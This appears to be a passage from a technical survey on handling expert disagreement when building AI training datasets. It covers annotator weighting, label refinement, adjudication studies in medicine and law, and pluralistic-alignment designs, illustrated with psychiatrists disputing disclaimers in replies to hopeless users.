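Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on four datasets labelled by people and on five sets of multiple-choice questions to which they added simulated errors. For Wikipedia comments labelled as personal attacks or not, they used labels from the 150 most accurate and the 150 least accurate of 4,048 crowd workers. With one label per comment, the method reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. It made almost no difference on a dataset of emotions labelled by trained raters of similar quality.

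A panel of qualified professionals is more like the trained raters than it is like a pool of the best and worst crowd workers. Builders who have screened their experts should therefore expect much smaller gains than the first result suggests. The method could still help if a few experts rush through the work or answer questions outside their specialty.

Dawid and Skene's method can fail when most annotators are unreliable. In one test with simulated errors and four answer options, one annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. A model trained on the method's labels answered 19.4% of questions correctly, worse than guessing. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that the unreliable majority had pulled the method toward the wrong consensus. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 44.9% and the new method 56.6%.

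The newer method probably resists this partly because the model has some prior information about the questions, which acts as an extra vote. That helps when the questions have right answers. In a dispute over values, the method could rate experts as reliable because their views resemble the model's existing habits. Ghiasvand and colleagues don't test this, and say they are interested in differences in reliability, not in preserving disagreement.

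Builders also cannot yet apply the method to written demonstrations, because it needs a fixed list of possible answers. They could apply it to a single feature, such as whether a reply should have a disclaimer, but its estimates of expertise are least accurate when there are only two options. On one set of two-option questions, it estimated an expertise of 28% for an annotator who was right 90% of the time.

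### Replacing weak demonstrations

Selection can also apply to individual demonstrations. Ye and colleagues propose iterative label refinement, in which a model suggests replacements for the answers it learned from and a person or another model decides which to accept. They designed it for demonstrations that contain many errors.

Each round splits the dataset in half and trains a separate model on each half. Each model then answers the prompts from the half it has not seen, so that it cannot repeat mistakes it memorised. A judge compares each new answer with the existing one and chooses the better. The accepted answers go into the dataset, capped in most experiments at 15% of it per round. The next round trains new models from scratch on the revised data.

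To test this on people, Ye and colleagues collected 1,000 answers to instructions, giving workers one to two minutes to write each one. Judges then took 30 seconds to a minute to decide whether to replace each answer with a model's. One worker had explained a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a natural forest that doesn't appear on maps, and a judge replaced this with the model's correct explanation. In both rounds, for more than a fifth of the prompts, judges were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better.

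Using comparisons to refine the data improved the final model more than the usual approach of training the model on them directly. Performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced answers without comparing them, so the judges' choices mattered. On tasks with right answers, a judge who picks the better answer more than half the time is enough to improve the data.

In a framework disagreement, the same procedure would gradually impose the judge's framework. Suppose a third of the replies in a dataset, all by C, have a disclaimer, and the judge always prefers a reply without one but otherwise leaves the dataset alone. The models trained on the two halves would leave out the disclaimer in about two thirds of their suggestions, so the judge would want to replace about 22% of the dataset but could replace only 15% under the limit. The share of replies with disclaimers would fall from 33% to 18%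 in the first round and to about 3% in the second. A judge who always preferred disclaimers would raise the share to 48% and then 63%.

In this case, the method would have replaced a third of the psychiatrists' work by the last version of the file without correcting any errors. A builder who uses the method can reduce this risk by having the judge give a reason for each replacement and accepting only those that fix a mistake the original author would admit to.

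### Dropping disputed cases

The simplest form of selection is to remove the cases on which experts disagree. The ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020 to test whether models can predict basic moral judgements, consists mainly of clear-cut scenarios. This is reasonable for a test, because a model that fails on easy cases has a serious problem and a disputed case has no agreed answer to score against. When producing training data, the specialists in Islamic ethics described earlier also dropped a few answers on which their reviewers could not agree.

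Dropping disputed cases from training data changes the mix of cases the dataset covers. HealthBench's physicians disagreed more than twice as often when the user's message lacked context or was ambiguous, so removing every disputed case would remove a larger share of those messages than of others. A good reply to such a message often asks a question, so the dataset would contain fewer examples of asking. Cases that only one expert has seen would stay in the dataset even if other experts would disagree about them.

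Users will still send the model messages like the ones the builder removed, and its replies will draw on its earlier training and the remaining demonstrations. Suppose a builder drops every message from a user who feels hopeless because the psychiatrists disagreed about disclaimers, but keeps several hundred messages about insomnia and headaches, with replies that have no disclaimer. The model may well omit the disclaimer for the hopeless user too, in which case the physicians who wrote about insomnia will have unknowingly settled the psychiatrists' dispute.

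The model may also express too much confidence. If every remaining demonstration gives a definite answer that all the experts accepted, none shows how to say that qualified people disagree. This is an inference from how fine-tuning works, not an experimental finding, and a model may have learned to express doubt during earlier training. But a builder who also removes disputed cases from the test data can't check whether the model is overconfident on them. A better approach is to reserve the dropped prompts for testing the finished model and have the experts who disagreed read its answers.

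## Adjudication: letting a third expert or a panel decide

A builder who doesn't want to drop a disputed case can have another expert or a panel settle it. Adjudication works well when one expert has noticed something that the others missed. When experts want different things from an answer, adjudication still produces a single answer, but that answer depends largely on who adjudicates.

### The two procedures

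When a third expert adjudicates, two experts first answer every case independently. If their answers match, the answer goes into the dataset. If not, a third expert, usually a more senior one, reviews the case and decides. In the panel version, three or more experts answer independently, then debate the cases on which they differ until they all agree. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, list both alongside majority voting as the usual ways to settle disputes over medical images.

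When two experts disagree on a yes-or-no question, a third expert's ruling gives the same result as a majority vote of three, because the third expert has to side with one of the other two. This holds only if the third expert would have answered the same way without knowing that the case was disputed. Using the third expert only for disputed cases is also cheaper. If two experts disagree on 300 of 1,000 cases, the builder pays for 2,300 judgements instead of 3,000. A panel costs more, but its members can change their minds after hearing each other's reasons.

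Written demonstrations complicate both procedures because someone must first decide whether two replies differ in substance, and the adjudicator can write a new reply instead of choosing one. The studies in this section concern labels and short answers, so they are better evidence of how adjudication changes judgements than of how it changes prose.

### What discussion found in eye photographs

Some of the best evidence for panels comes from diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs of the retina as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs independently, then discuss every photograph they disagreed on until they reached consensus.

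Each specialist alone caught between 74% and 82% of the photographs whose final grade was moderate or worse disease. The majority of the three caught 88.1%, and the other 11.9% were identified only in discussion.

Discussion helped partly because many disputes were about something visible. An early sign of the disease is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that is easy to overlook. If one specialist sees it and two don't, a majority vote discards the observation, but in a discussion the one who saw it can point it out. Dust on a lens can also be mistaken for a lesion, and it can recur in many photographs from the same camera. A specialist who recognises the dust can correct the others on all of them.

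Krause and colleagues also had three ophthalmologists grade the photographs, and a retina specialist looked for the likely cause whenever their majority grade differed from the panel's. Missed microaneurysms explained 36% of these differences, and image artefacts such as dust explained 20%. Another 16% came from uncertainty over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can determine whether the disease is graded mild or moderate.

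Besides finding lesions, the specialists on the panel agreed on more precise definitions of the grades. The official definitions left some cases unclear, such as whether an eye with numerous haemorrhages has moderate or severe disease. Many of the specialists' disputes disappeared once they had agreed on the new definitions. They said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in everyday practice. The 11.9% may therefore include some photographs whose grade changed because the definitions were more precise, as well as those with overlooked lesions. The figure also depends on the panel's final grades being correct, and nobody examined the patients again to check.

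The effect on the AI model is harder to judge. For moderate or worse disease, the model's AUC (the probability that it scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one) rose from 0.942 in an earlier version to 0.986. But Krause and colleagues had also added training images, raised the image resolution, changed the network's design and trained it to predict all five grades. They used the adjudicated images only to choose settings and test the model. The 1.6 million training images had unadjudicated grades.

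Adjudicated grades made improvements easier to see. For mild or worse disease, a higher image resolution raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against adjudicated grades, but hardly changed it against majority grades. The researchers chose settings using only 3,737 adjudicated photographs, about 0.2% of the number used for training. A builder who cannot adjudicate every demonstration could adjudicate a small set and use it to compare models.

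The arguments that experts exchange can be useful too. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with ten eye-care professionals who were not specialists. All of them learned which of their labels were wrong, and some also read the experts' discussions. Those who read the discussions better understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis. The study was small and tested people, not models, but it suggests that an adjudicator's reasons are worth recording and, in some cases, including in the demonstration.

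### What a senior haematologist had to settle

Adjudicators often spend much of their time on differences that don't matter. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), four oncologists used years of hospital records to answer 500 questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two of the four answered each question, and a senior haematologist reviewed their disagreements.

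| Outcome | Share of the 500 questions |
|---|---|
| The two oncologists agreed at once | 65.2% |
| Included after adjudication | 28.6% |
| Excluded | 6.2% |

Of the 143 answers included after adjudication, the haematologist judged that 39.2% involved interchangeable or equivalent responses and 36.4% involved a disagreement with no clinical significance. Only 8.4% (12 answers) involved a clinically significant disagreement. A builder who counted every mismatch as a dispute would have greatly overestimated how often these oncologists disagreed about something important.

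Moll and colleagues asked 200 questions that needed a single record, 200 that required comparing records over time and 100 that applied clinical criteria to many documents. All 200 single-record questions, the simplest kind, stayed in, but about one in ten of the others were excluded. Adjudication can therefore make a dataset slightly easier, just as dropping disputed cases does.

Adjudication also left some mistakes. Moll and colleagues later tested an AI system on the questions, and the haematologist examined the 115 answers that differed from the reference. In 11 cases the system was right and the reference was wrong, and in another 39 both answers were defensible. The answers that matched may contain further errors. A builder can check demonstrations the same way, by sending an expert the cases where a capable model's answer differs from the adjudicated one.

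### How an adjudicator can install a standard

A third expert who is stricter than the other two can make the whole dataset stricter than either of them would have. This seems to have happened in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026), a study of French court decisions. Three of its authors, all trained in French civil law, judged whether a passage applied a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it. Two of them labelled all 1,015 passage-article pairs and disagreed on 339 (a kappa of 0.33). The third decided those 339.

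The published totals make it possible to work out how the rulings fell.

| First expert | Second expert | Pairs | Third expert ruled yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 425 | Not asked |
| Yes | No | 83 | 9 |
| No | Yes | 256 | 16 |
| No | No | 251 | Not asked |

The third expert said no in 314 of the 339 disputes, or 92.6%. The first expert had said yes to 50% of all pairs and the second to 67%, but only 44% are labeled yes in the finished dataset.

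Floro and colleagues note that the third expert sided with the first in 73.5% of disputes, and suggest that the first expert read the articles more restrictively than the second. But that figure is high mainly because the first expert had said no in most of the disputes. When only the first expert had said yes, the third overruled that expert in 74 of 83 cases. The final share of pairs labeled yes is close to the 42% that would have resulted from counting a pair as a yes only if the first two experts both said yes. An adjudicator who always said yes would have produced 75%.

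One dispute concerned a court's ruling that a copy of a credit offer was only a "beginning of proof in writing". The second expert said that the court had applied the Civil Code's article on evidence, which uses the same phrase. The first expert disagreed because consumer credit has its own code with its own rules of proof, and the third expert sided with the first. Their argument is reasonable, and the third expert may have had equally good reasons in most of the other disputes. Courts may also be less likely to have applied the article in passages that lawyers disagree about. But because the third expert labelled only disputed pairs, nobody can tell whether the "no" labels resulted from the cases themselves or from a stricter standard. A builder could find out by including some agreed pairs in the adjudicator's work without saying which they are.

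The choice of standard also changes which models appear to perform well. Floro and colleagues asked ten language models the same yes-or-no question without training them on the task. The difference is clearest for three of the models.

| Share of answers matching | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first expert | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| The second expert | 47% | 67% | 69% |
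| The adjudicated labels | 65% | 63% | 49% |

LLaMA-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the ten models by the adjudicated labels and the least accurate by the second expert's. Its answer was yes for only 22% of pairs, compared with 94% for Gemma-2-27B, so it scored well under a strict standard. The ranking changes much less under measures that correct for chance, but a builder who looked only at accuracy would choose a different model depending on who had settled the disputes.

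Floro and colleagues also trained a combination of models on the final labels. It made 66 false positives, predicting yes when the final label was no. Of these, 45 were on disputed pairs, where its false positive rate was 14.3%, compared with 8.4% on agreed pairs. Floro and colleagues conclude that models fail where experts disagree, and most of the individual models showed the same pattern. However, in all 45 cases, one of the first two experts had also said yes. The models may have got the answer wrong, or they may have failed to predict the third expert's ruling.

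### What revision and discussion change

In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, law students labelled legal provisions and then reconsidered their disputed labels. One of the researchers then acted as arbiter, examining all the remaining conflicts and correcting labels that broke the guidelines. The researchers hoped this would remove the mistakes and leave only genuine disagreements.

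| What the students had labelled | Kappa at first | After their own second look | After the arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Scope of a rule | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Obligations | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Powers | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Rights | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, one arbiter edited all the students' labels, and agreement rose so much that the researchers doubted their own procedure. They say the arbiter had more likely applied the guidelines according to his own interpretation. Some increase was inevitable, since two sets of labels that follow the same person's reading will match whether or not that reading is right.

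Some of the disputes had no obvious answer. For example, a provision that member states "shall establish a legal and administrative framework" can be read as an obligation, because states have to do it, or as a power, because it lets them make rules for others. The students also labelled 20 provisions a second time and did not always choose the same label. The researchers take this as a sign that several readings can be valid. An arbiter who settles such a case is choosing a convention, and the dataset should describe the decision that way.

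Negotiation can have a smaller effect than arbitration. In *Annotators-in-the-loop*, Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues (2023) chose not to use a senior reviser. They asked nine Italian lawyers to mark the parts of 50 court judgments, such as the background, claims, reasoning and decision. The lawyers met three times to renegotiate the guidelines and could change their earlier labels as they went.

On average, the lawyers left 96% of the labelled passages unchanged from one stage to the next, although some revised much more than others. They did change the rules in their meetings. For example, they agreed that a decision can appear in the middle of the reasoning, because judges often announce a conclusion before the formal ruling at the end. But they continued to disagree about where reasoning stopped and decision began. They reported feeling slightly more certain after the meetings, and all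 but one of those who answered a questionnaire were satisfied with their work. Zanoli and colleagues had no group that worked without meetings, so they could not measure how much negotiation affected agreement.

In a 2022 experiment by Lee and colleagues, pairs of annotators wrote guidelines together. Agreement improved within each pair but was much worse between people from different pairs, apparently because each pair had developed its own standard. High agreement within one panel is therefore weak evidence that another panel would reach the same answers. A builder can test this by giving the same few dozen cases to two panels that have no contact.

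Published datasets rarely let outsiders make such comparisons. *I beg to differ* (2023), Braun's review of annotated legal datasets, found that every dataset it examined had removed all traces of disagreement. Readers of these datasets can't tell a label everyone agreed on from one an arbiter imposed.

### Seniority and conformity

People in a discussion may also concede for reasons unrelated to the case. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, began by watching three sleep technologists settle disputes in person. The technologists mostly discussed the guidelines, but they sometimes joked about each other's grading or backgrounds. The discussion also tended to favour the most dominant members and those who seemed most expert. A video call had similar problems.

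Schaekermann and colleagues therefore built a system that hid everyone's identity and credentials. They divided 36 technologists into 12 panels of three and gave each panel a different patient's overnight recording. The technologists first worked alone, classifying each 30-second segment as waking or one of four stages of sleep. They then took turns reviewing the segments they disagreed on. In each turn, a technologist could see the others' classifications and reasons, and had to cite at least one rule from the guidelines.

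The panels initially disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 segments, or 44%. After all three members had taken a turn, 37% of those disputes remained. One participant said, "Sometimes I still disagreed. Other times I changed my perspective." Each member had only one turn, so whoever went first could not answer later arguments, and a longer exchange might have settled more. But not every settled dispute shows persuasion, because if the first two members agreed, the last could end the dispute just by giving in.

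Disputes were more likely to persist in panels whose members had different amounts of experience, and more likely to end in agreement when members held different credentials. The system hid the credentials, so deference to rank probably doesn't explain the agreement. With only 12 panels, one or two unusual ones could have produced either pattern. The in-person sessions are more direct evidence of deference, although they involved just three people.

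Whether a dispute was resolved depended more on its type than on who was on the panel. Disagreements about whether the recording showed certain features, especially slow brain waves, were much harder to resolve than others. In the early in-person sessions, some disputes ended without argument as soon as someone adjusted the display. As with the eye photographs, the same data had looked different to different people. One participant thought that truly subjective cases should be recognised as such, and Schaekermann and colleagues agree that panels should not force an artificial consensus on them.

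### The case against adjudicating framework disagreement

Jafari and colleagues expect adjudication to fail for disputes like the one between their psychiatrists, partly because the psychiatrists still agreed poorly after spending 90 minutes discussing the scales and practice replies. They also argue that more discussion might make the psychiatrists conform to each other instead of judging independently.

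The 90 minutes are weak evidence about adjudication because they came before the rating. The retina specialists found lesions they had missed when they went back over their disagreements, but the psychiatrists never went back over the replies they disagreed on. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that further calibration might address some differences between frameworks. Their concern about conformity has better support, from the sleep technologists' meetings and from Lee and colleagues' pairs. Hiding names and asking for written reasons should reduce deference, but it won't stop a panel from developing its own standard.

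Their next reason is that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different frameworks, so adjudication would require one of them to abandon a clinical philosophy. This is convincing for disclaimers, where Rater C applied a clear rule almost every time. But experts can follow a ruling without believing it, just as they can follow a written standard. And some of the differences between the psychiatrists' scores may not have been about frameworks. Most of the myeloma disputes sent to adjudication turned out to be equivalent answers or clinically unimportant differences. If even a third of the psychiatrists' disputes were of that kind, adjudication would be worth doing just to identify the rest.

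Finally, Jafari and colleagues argue that adjudication assumes there is a correct answer that discussion can reveal. Where there isn't one, they warn, adjudication can create a false consensus that ignores valid professional views. This is a good objection to treating an adjudicated answer as the truth, but a weaker one to adjudication itself. An adjudicator can also settle a question that has no single correct answer, as long as nobody presents the ruling as the correct one.

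Courts do this regularly. Floro and colleagues cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that legal concepts have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of uncertain cases. A judge still has to decide the cases in the penumbra, and Floro and colleagues justify using a single final label on similar grounds. Clinicians who meet to discuss a patient also have to choose a treatment, even if they disagree about which is best. An AI assistant likewise has to send some reply to a person who feels hopeless.

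The comparison with judges and clinicians supports making a decision, but it doesn't justify hiding the disagreement. Judges usually give reasons, the losing side can often appeal, and in many courts judges who disagree can publish a dissent. Clinicians can change a treatment that isn't working. A dataset adjudicator typically works for the developer, and one ruling may affect replies to very many people who don't know about it. The developer could at least keep the adjudicator's reasons, record who disagreed and reopen the question when new evidence appears. The dataset can also contain more than one reply to a prompt, even though the assistant can send only one at a time.

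### The three psychiatrists

Suppose the developer asks Psychiatrists A and C to answer 100 messages from people who feel hopeless. The two psychiatrists disagree about the disclaimer every time, so a third, D, rules on all 100. The file will contain no disclaimers if D shares A's view, and one in every reply if D shares C's. A model trained on the file will follow D's preference at any sampling temperature. Training on both A's and C's replies would at least have kept each standard in half of the data.

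Seniority doesn't help much with this choice. D may have treated more suicidal patients than A and C together, and so be better at judging whether a reply misses a warning sign, but that experience doesn't determine how much risk of confusion is acceptable to keep someone talking. If 40% of experienced psychiatrists favour disclaimers, choosing D from them at random carries a 40% chance of imposing the minority view on the whole file. The developer could use a different adjudicator for each message, but then about 40% of the replies would have disclaimers. The developer would have paid for adjudication and still trained the model on a mixture, roughly as averaging does.

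If all three psychiatrists met as a panel, they would probably start with simpler problems, such as a crisis line B forgot or whether the service already shows a notice that the assistant is an AI. They might then agree that a reply should ask whether the user is safe and whether anyone is with him. These changes would improve all three replies, whatever the panel decided about the disclaimer.

The panel might also resolve the disagreement over the disclaimer by writing a new reply, which a vote between the original replies could not produce. The new reply could mention in passing, in A's warm style, that the assistant is an AI and would like the user to talk to someone who can be there with him. A might find this harmless, B might think it still encourages the user to seek help, and C might accept it as clear enough. Written demonstrations have an advantage over scores here because experts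 can rewrite a reply until it meets several standards.

The developer would still need to know whether the psychiatrists had changed their minds or were only being polite. It could find out by giving each of them new messages a few weeks later and asking them to write replies alone. If C includes the same gentle sentence as the others, the panel has probably reached a shared view. If C goes back to a separate, explicit disclaimer, C had accepted the compromise only to reach agreement, and the developer should record the case as a ruling rather than a consensus.

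## Keeping the disagreement in the dataset

If the psychiatrists never agree about the disclaimer, the developer can keep all three replies and record which standard each one follows. Plain training on this file produces the mixture described earlier, so the developer also has to decide what the model should do with the differences. Researchers call this problem pluralistic alignment, which means building AI systems that represent a range of human values and views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to be pluralistic, and each needs a different dataset.

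| Kind of pluralism | What goes into the dataset | How the model answers the hopeless user |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | One reply that sets out the competing views | Explains that psychiatrists disagree about disclaimers, and why |
| Steerable | A's, B's and C's replies, each tagged with its standard | Follows the standard named in the tag |
| Distributional | Replies in the proportions that the whole profession would give | Adds a disclaimer as often as psychiatrists would |

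Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. The three designs are easy to confuse because they all keep C's view in the file. But a model that adds the disclaimer to one reply in three might match the profession's proportions exactly, while its users would not learn that psychiatrists disagree and could not ask for C's version.

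### One reply that sets out the views

The example of the user who feels hopeless shows the main weakness of the Overton design. A person in crisis needs one reply, and an account of a professional dispute over disclaimers would not help him. Sorensen and colleagues accept that the kinds of pluralism they describe are not always desirable.

The design works better when experts disagree about something the user has to decide. A patient choosing between palliative care and aggressive treatment has to weigh comfort against a chance of living longer. Doctors disagree about how to weigh these too, so a reply with both positions helps the patient choose. The disclaimer, however, is a decision for whoever runs the service. The three psychiatrists' views would be a good answer to a hospital manager who asked whether a support chatbot should always say that it is an AI.

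Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, propose judging such a reply by two figures:

coverage = supported views in the reply / all supported views

validity = supported views in the reply / all views in the reply

A supported view is one that people in the relevant group hold or consider defensible. If psychiatrists hold three positions on disclaimers, and a reply gives two of them plus one unsupported position, coverage and validity are both 2/3. A model could raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate, but its validity would fall.

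Current models seem to leave out many views. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked a representative US sample of about 1,200 people how well replies from eight models represented their views on 60 questions. They used the ratings to sort participants into opinion groups, and counted a group as covered if it rated the reply above a threshold. The models' average coverage was between 0.35 and 0.41.

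A different method gave a much higher figure in medicine. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. Twelve models answered in free text. The relevant values were drawn from the four duties that MedEthEx used, including respect for autonomy and avoiding harm. On average, the models' replies mentioned 86% of these values, with both sides of the dilemma counted equally.

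The standards differed as well as the questions. A classifier can find a mention of autonomy in one sentence, while Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked people whether a reply represented their views. A reply could mention C's worry about confusion but describe it in a way that C would reject. Asking people is the stricter test, and the better one for a dataset of expert views. The builder can run it by showing each expert the finished reply.

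Training can improve a model's coverage of different views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model trained to cover several views with a model prompted to do so and with Modular Pluralism, a system that combines several specialised models. The trained model did best on both coverage and accuracy, and the result held when the researchers changed the automatic scorer.

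### Which views are in range

Someone still has to decide which views belong in the reply. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people for answers, grouping similar ones, and then polling on which are reasonable, with a minimum level of support for inclusion. A 10% minimum would include a view held by a third of psychiatrists but exclude the view of one psychiatrist in 50, even if that psychiatrist had been the first to notice a real danger.

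A builder who preserves disagreement therefore still has to make value choices, but experts may find these easier to share. A might accept C's reply as competent while preferring another, so the two could agree on the range of competent replies without agreeing on the best one. Wu and Bodhwani recommend recording who proposed each view, who judged it relevant or defensible, and where those judges disagreed. Outsiders could then challenge the range.

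Presenting a fringe view beside a settled one can also mislead. If 98% of cardiologists consider a treatment dangerous, a reply that gives each side a paragraph makes the question look open. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, suggest a balanced presentation when the competing views are equally justified and a proportional one when there is a justified consensus. The rule is sensible, but the builder has to know which situation applies, and a large majority is not always justified. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a reply could also state how much support each view has.

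### Replies tagged by standard

In the steerable design, the developer adds a tag to each prompt, a line naming the expert or the standard. This cuts the lowest possible loss on the disclaimer from 0.64 to 0, because C's tag always goes with a disclaimer and the other experts' tags never do. Lowering the sampling temperature also no longer removes C's view, because an ideal model adds the disclaimer at any temperature when it sees C's tag.

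In the case of the hopeless user, the operator of the service would normally choose the tag. An operator that already shows a notice on every page might choose A's standard, and one whose users often mistake the software for a clinician might choose C's. Either way, the user gets one consistent reply.

A change in the right direction isn't enough to show that steering works. Wu and Bodhwani measure

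improvement = distance from the target without the tag − distance with the tag

If the untagged model adds a disclaimer to a third of its replies and the tagged model to 90%, the distance from C's practice of always adding one falls from 0.67 to 0.10. But the tagged model's disclaimers might be cold legal notices that C would never write, so the developer should also ask C to read the replies. The developer should then check that the tag doesn't change unrelated advice.

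A written description of C's standard may be a poor substitute for C's own demonstrations. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) tests whether information about experts, in this case three language-processing researchers and six people from the IT industry, helps a model match their subjective evaluations. The experts' stated criteria and reasoning often helped less than expected, perhaps because part of their judgement is hard to put into words. The study is small and covers evaluations, not demonstrations, but it gives a developer some reason to collect replies from C instead of only asking C for a rule.

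An even cheaper option is to simulate the experts. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) built a system that generates different perspectives on health questions, and they report gains in all three kinds of pluralism across seven models. A model generated these perspectives, so the gains don't show that real clinicians would recognise their own views in them.

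If users control the tag, they can choose the expert whose answer they like. Someone who wants to stop taking a medicine could try one standard after another until they get a reply that supports stopping. Patients already choose doctors and seek second opinions, which is often good. But seeing another doctor takes much more effort than changing a tag, and the new doctor may ask what the first one said.

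Models can produce a similar effect without any tag. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models systematically covered fewer views once a user's belief was revealed. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can represent many views across the population while agreeing with each individual user. An explicit tag at least records which standard the user chose. For decisions with serious risks, a developer could fix the tag, or have the model state which standard it is following and how its answer would differ under the others.

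### Replies in the profession's proportions

The distributional design needs an estimate of the share of all psychiatrists who favour disclaimers, which the three psychiatrists can't supply. Even a random sample of 100 psychiatrists would leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Once the builder has a good estimate, plain training on replies with and without disclaimers in those proportions should produce a model that matches the proportions at a temperature of 1.

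Existing models don't behave this way. Chandak and colleagues also gave their 50 dilemmas to 25 US physicians, who typically split about 18 to 7. When they gave each dilemma to each of 12 models ten times, 11 models made the same recommendation every time on at least half of the dilemmas. The models' answers varied no more on the dilemmas that divided physicians most, and removing the instruction to choose made little difference.

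Chandak and colleagues worry that a health service relying on one model would give every patient the same priorities. They estimated how much weight each model gave to the four values, and four models gave patient autonomy between 6% and 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These weights depend on how the researchers labelled the options, and the physicians were volunteers, mainly from academic hospitals. Still, most of the models were within the range of individual physicians, so the concern is more about uniform priorities than about strange advice from any one model.

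A distributional model would restore the variety by giving each patient randomly chosen advice. Patients already experience something like this, because their treatment depends on which doctor they see. But they know whom they saw and can ask for reasons. Sorensen and colleagues say this randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, which surely includes replies to suicidal users. They also warn that the model would express a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, unless the builder first excludes unreasonable answers.

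This design is better suited to research. Someone drafting a guideline might want to know how psychiatrists would react to it, and a model that gave only the majority's reaction would be misleading. Even when a model predicts the range of reactions, an overall score can hide a missing view. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group whose members choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% misplaces only a tenth of the probability but leaves out the third answer entirely.

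Sorensen and colleagues suspect that standard alignment training makes models worse at matching a population. They measured the distance between models' answers to survey questions and those of the US public, where 0 means identical. For Google's Gemma, the distance rose from 0.36 before alignment training to 0.52 after it. But some of the lost variety may survive within individual answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* finds that aligned models tend to write longer answers, each combining information that the original model would have spread over several.

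Most of this work measures how well models represent the public. Wu and Bodhwani classified 29 studies by whose views the models were meant to match. Their categories covered whole populations, countries or regions, and demographic subgroups, but not professional roles. A builder who wants a model to match psychiatrists' views has to assume that methods tested on the public also work for a profession.

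### How a model can learn separate experts

Adding a tag to the prompt is the simplest method for written demonstrations, because it changes only the text of the file. The model has to learn from the data how much the tag matters, which is harder when each expert has written few replies.

Another method gives each annotator a separate output head, a final layer that predicts only that person's answers, while all the heads share the layers that process the text. A and C would both contribute to what the model learns about warning signs, while their separate heads would learn to predict their different views of disclaimers. A head is easy to add for a yes-or-no label. For written replies, the closest equivalent is a small set of extra weights for each expert, which the developer can switch on and off. In both cases, a new expert has to answer enough prompts to train their own head or weights.

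The third method divides the model into sub-networks. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, did this with DeM-MoE. The "MoE" stands for "mixture of experts", but the experts in that phrase are sub-networks, not people. The model receives a text together with information about the annotator, including characteristics such as age and gender. A component known as a gate gives every sub-network a weight, and the model combines the outputs of the two or three with the highest weights:

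output = Σ weight of sub-network × output of sub-network

In a simplified version with two sub-networks, one might predict a boundaries score of 4 for a reply and the other a 2. If the gate weights them 0.9 and 0.1 for Rater A, the combined prediction is 3.8. With the weights reversed for Rater C, it is 2.2. Unlike separate heads, the sub-networks allow the model to use what it has learned about one annotator when predicting the scores of similar annotators.

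Xu and colleagues compared DeM-MoE with several other methods on five sets of ratings. DeM-MoE had the smallest average error for every demographic group on the largest set, in which 17,172 annotators rated 107,620 texts for toxicity. It also did best for most groups on ratings of offensiveness and of conversations between doctors and patients. A language model that received the annotator's characteristics as text in the prompt, much like a tag, did worse on these datasets even though it had more trainable parameters. The language model did best on a safety dataset where demographics predicted little.

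These results favour sub-networks when groups of annotators differ in consistent ways. A dataset builder with three psychiatrists doesn't have thousands of annotators for the gate to learn from, and would need to group them by school of practice rather than age or gender. DeM-MoE also predicts a number, so its advantage over prompt tags may not carry over to written replies, where a large language model can draw on much more of its earlier training.

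### Choosing a jury

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets the person using a system choose whose judgement it follows. The model learns to predict how each annotator would rate an item. The user specifies the mix of annotators on a jury, and the system combines their predicted ratings into a verdict.

For example, suppose a developer is deciding which replies are good enough to serve as demonstrations. Annotators like A would give one reply a 4 for boundaries, and annotators like C would give it a 2. With eight jurors like A and four like C, the median score is 4 and the reply passes. If those numbers are reversed, the median is 2 and it fails. An ordinary majority vote among the available annotators also depends on the mix of people voting, but usually nobody has chosen that mix deliberately or written it down.

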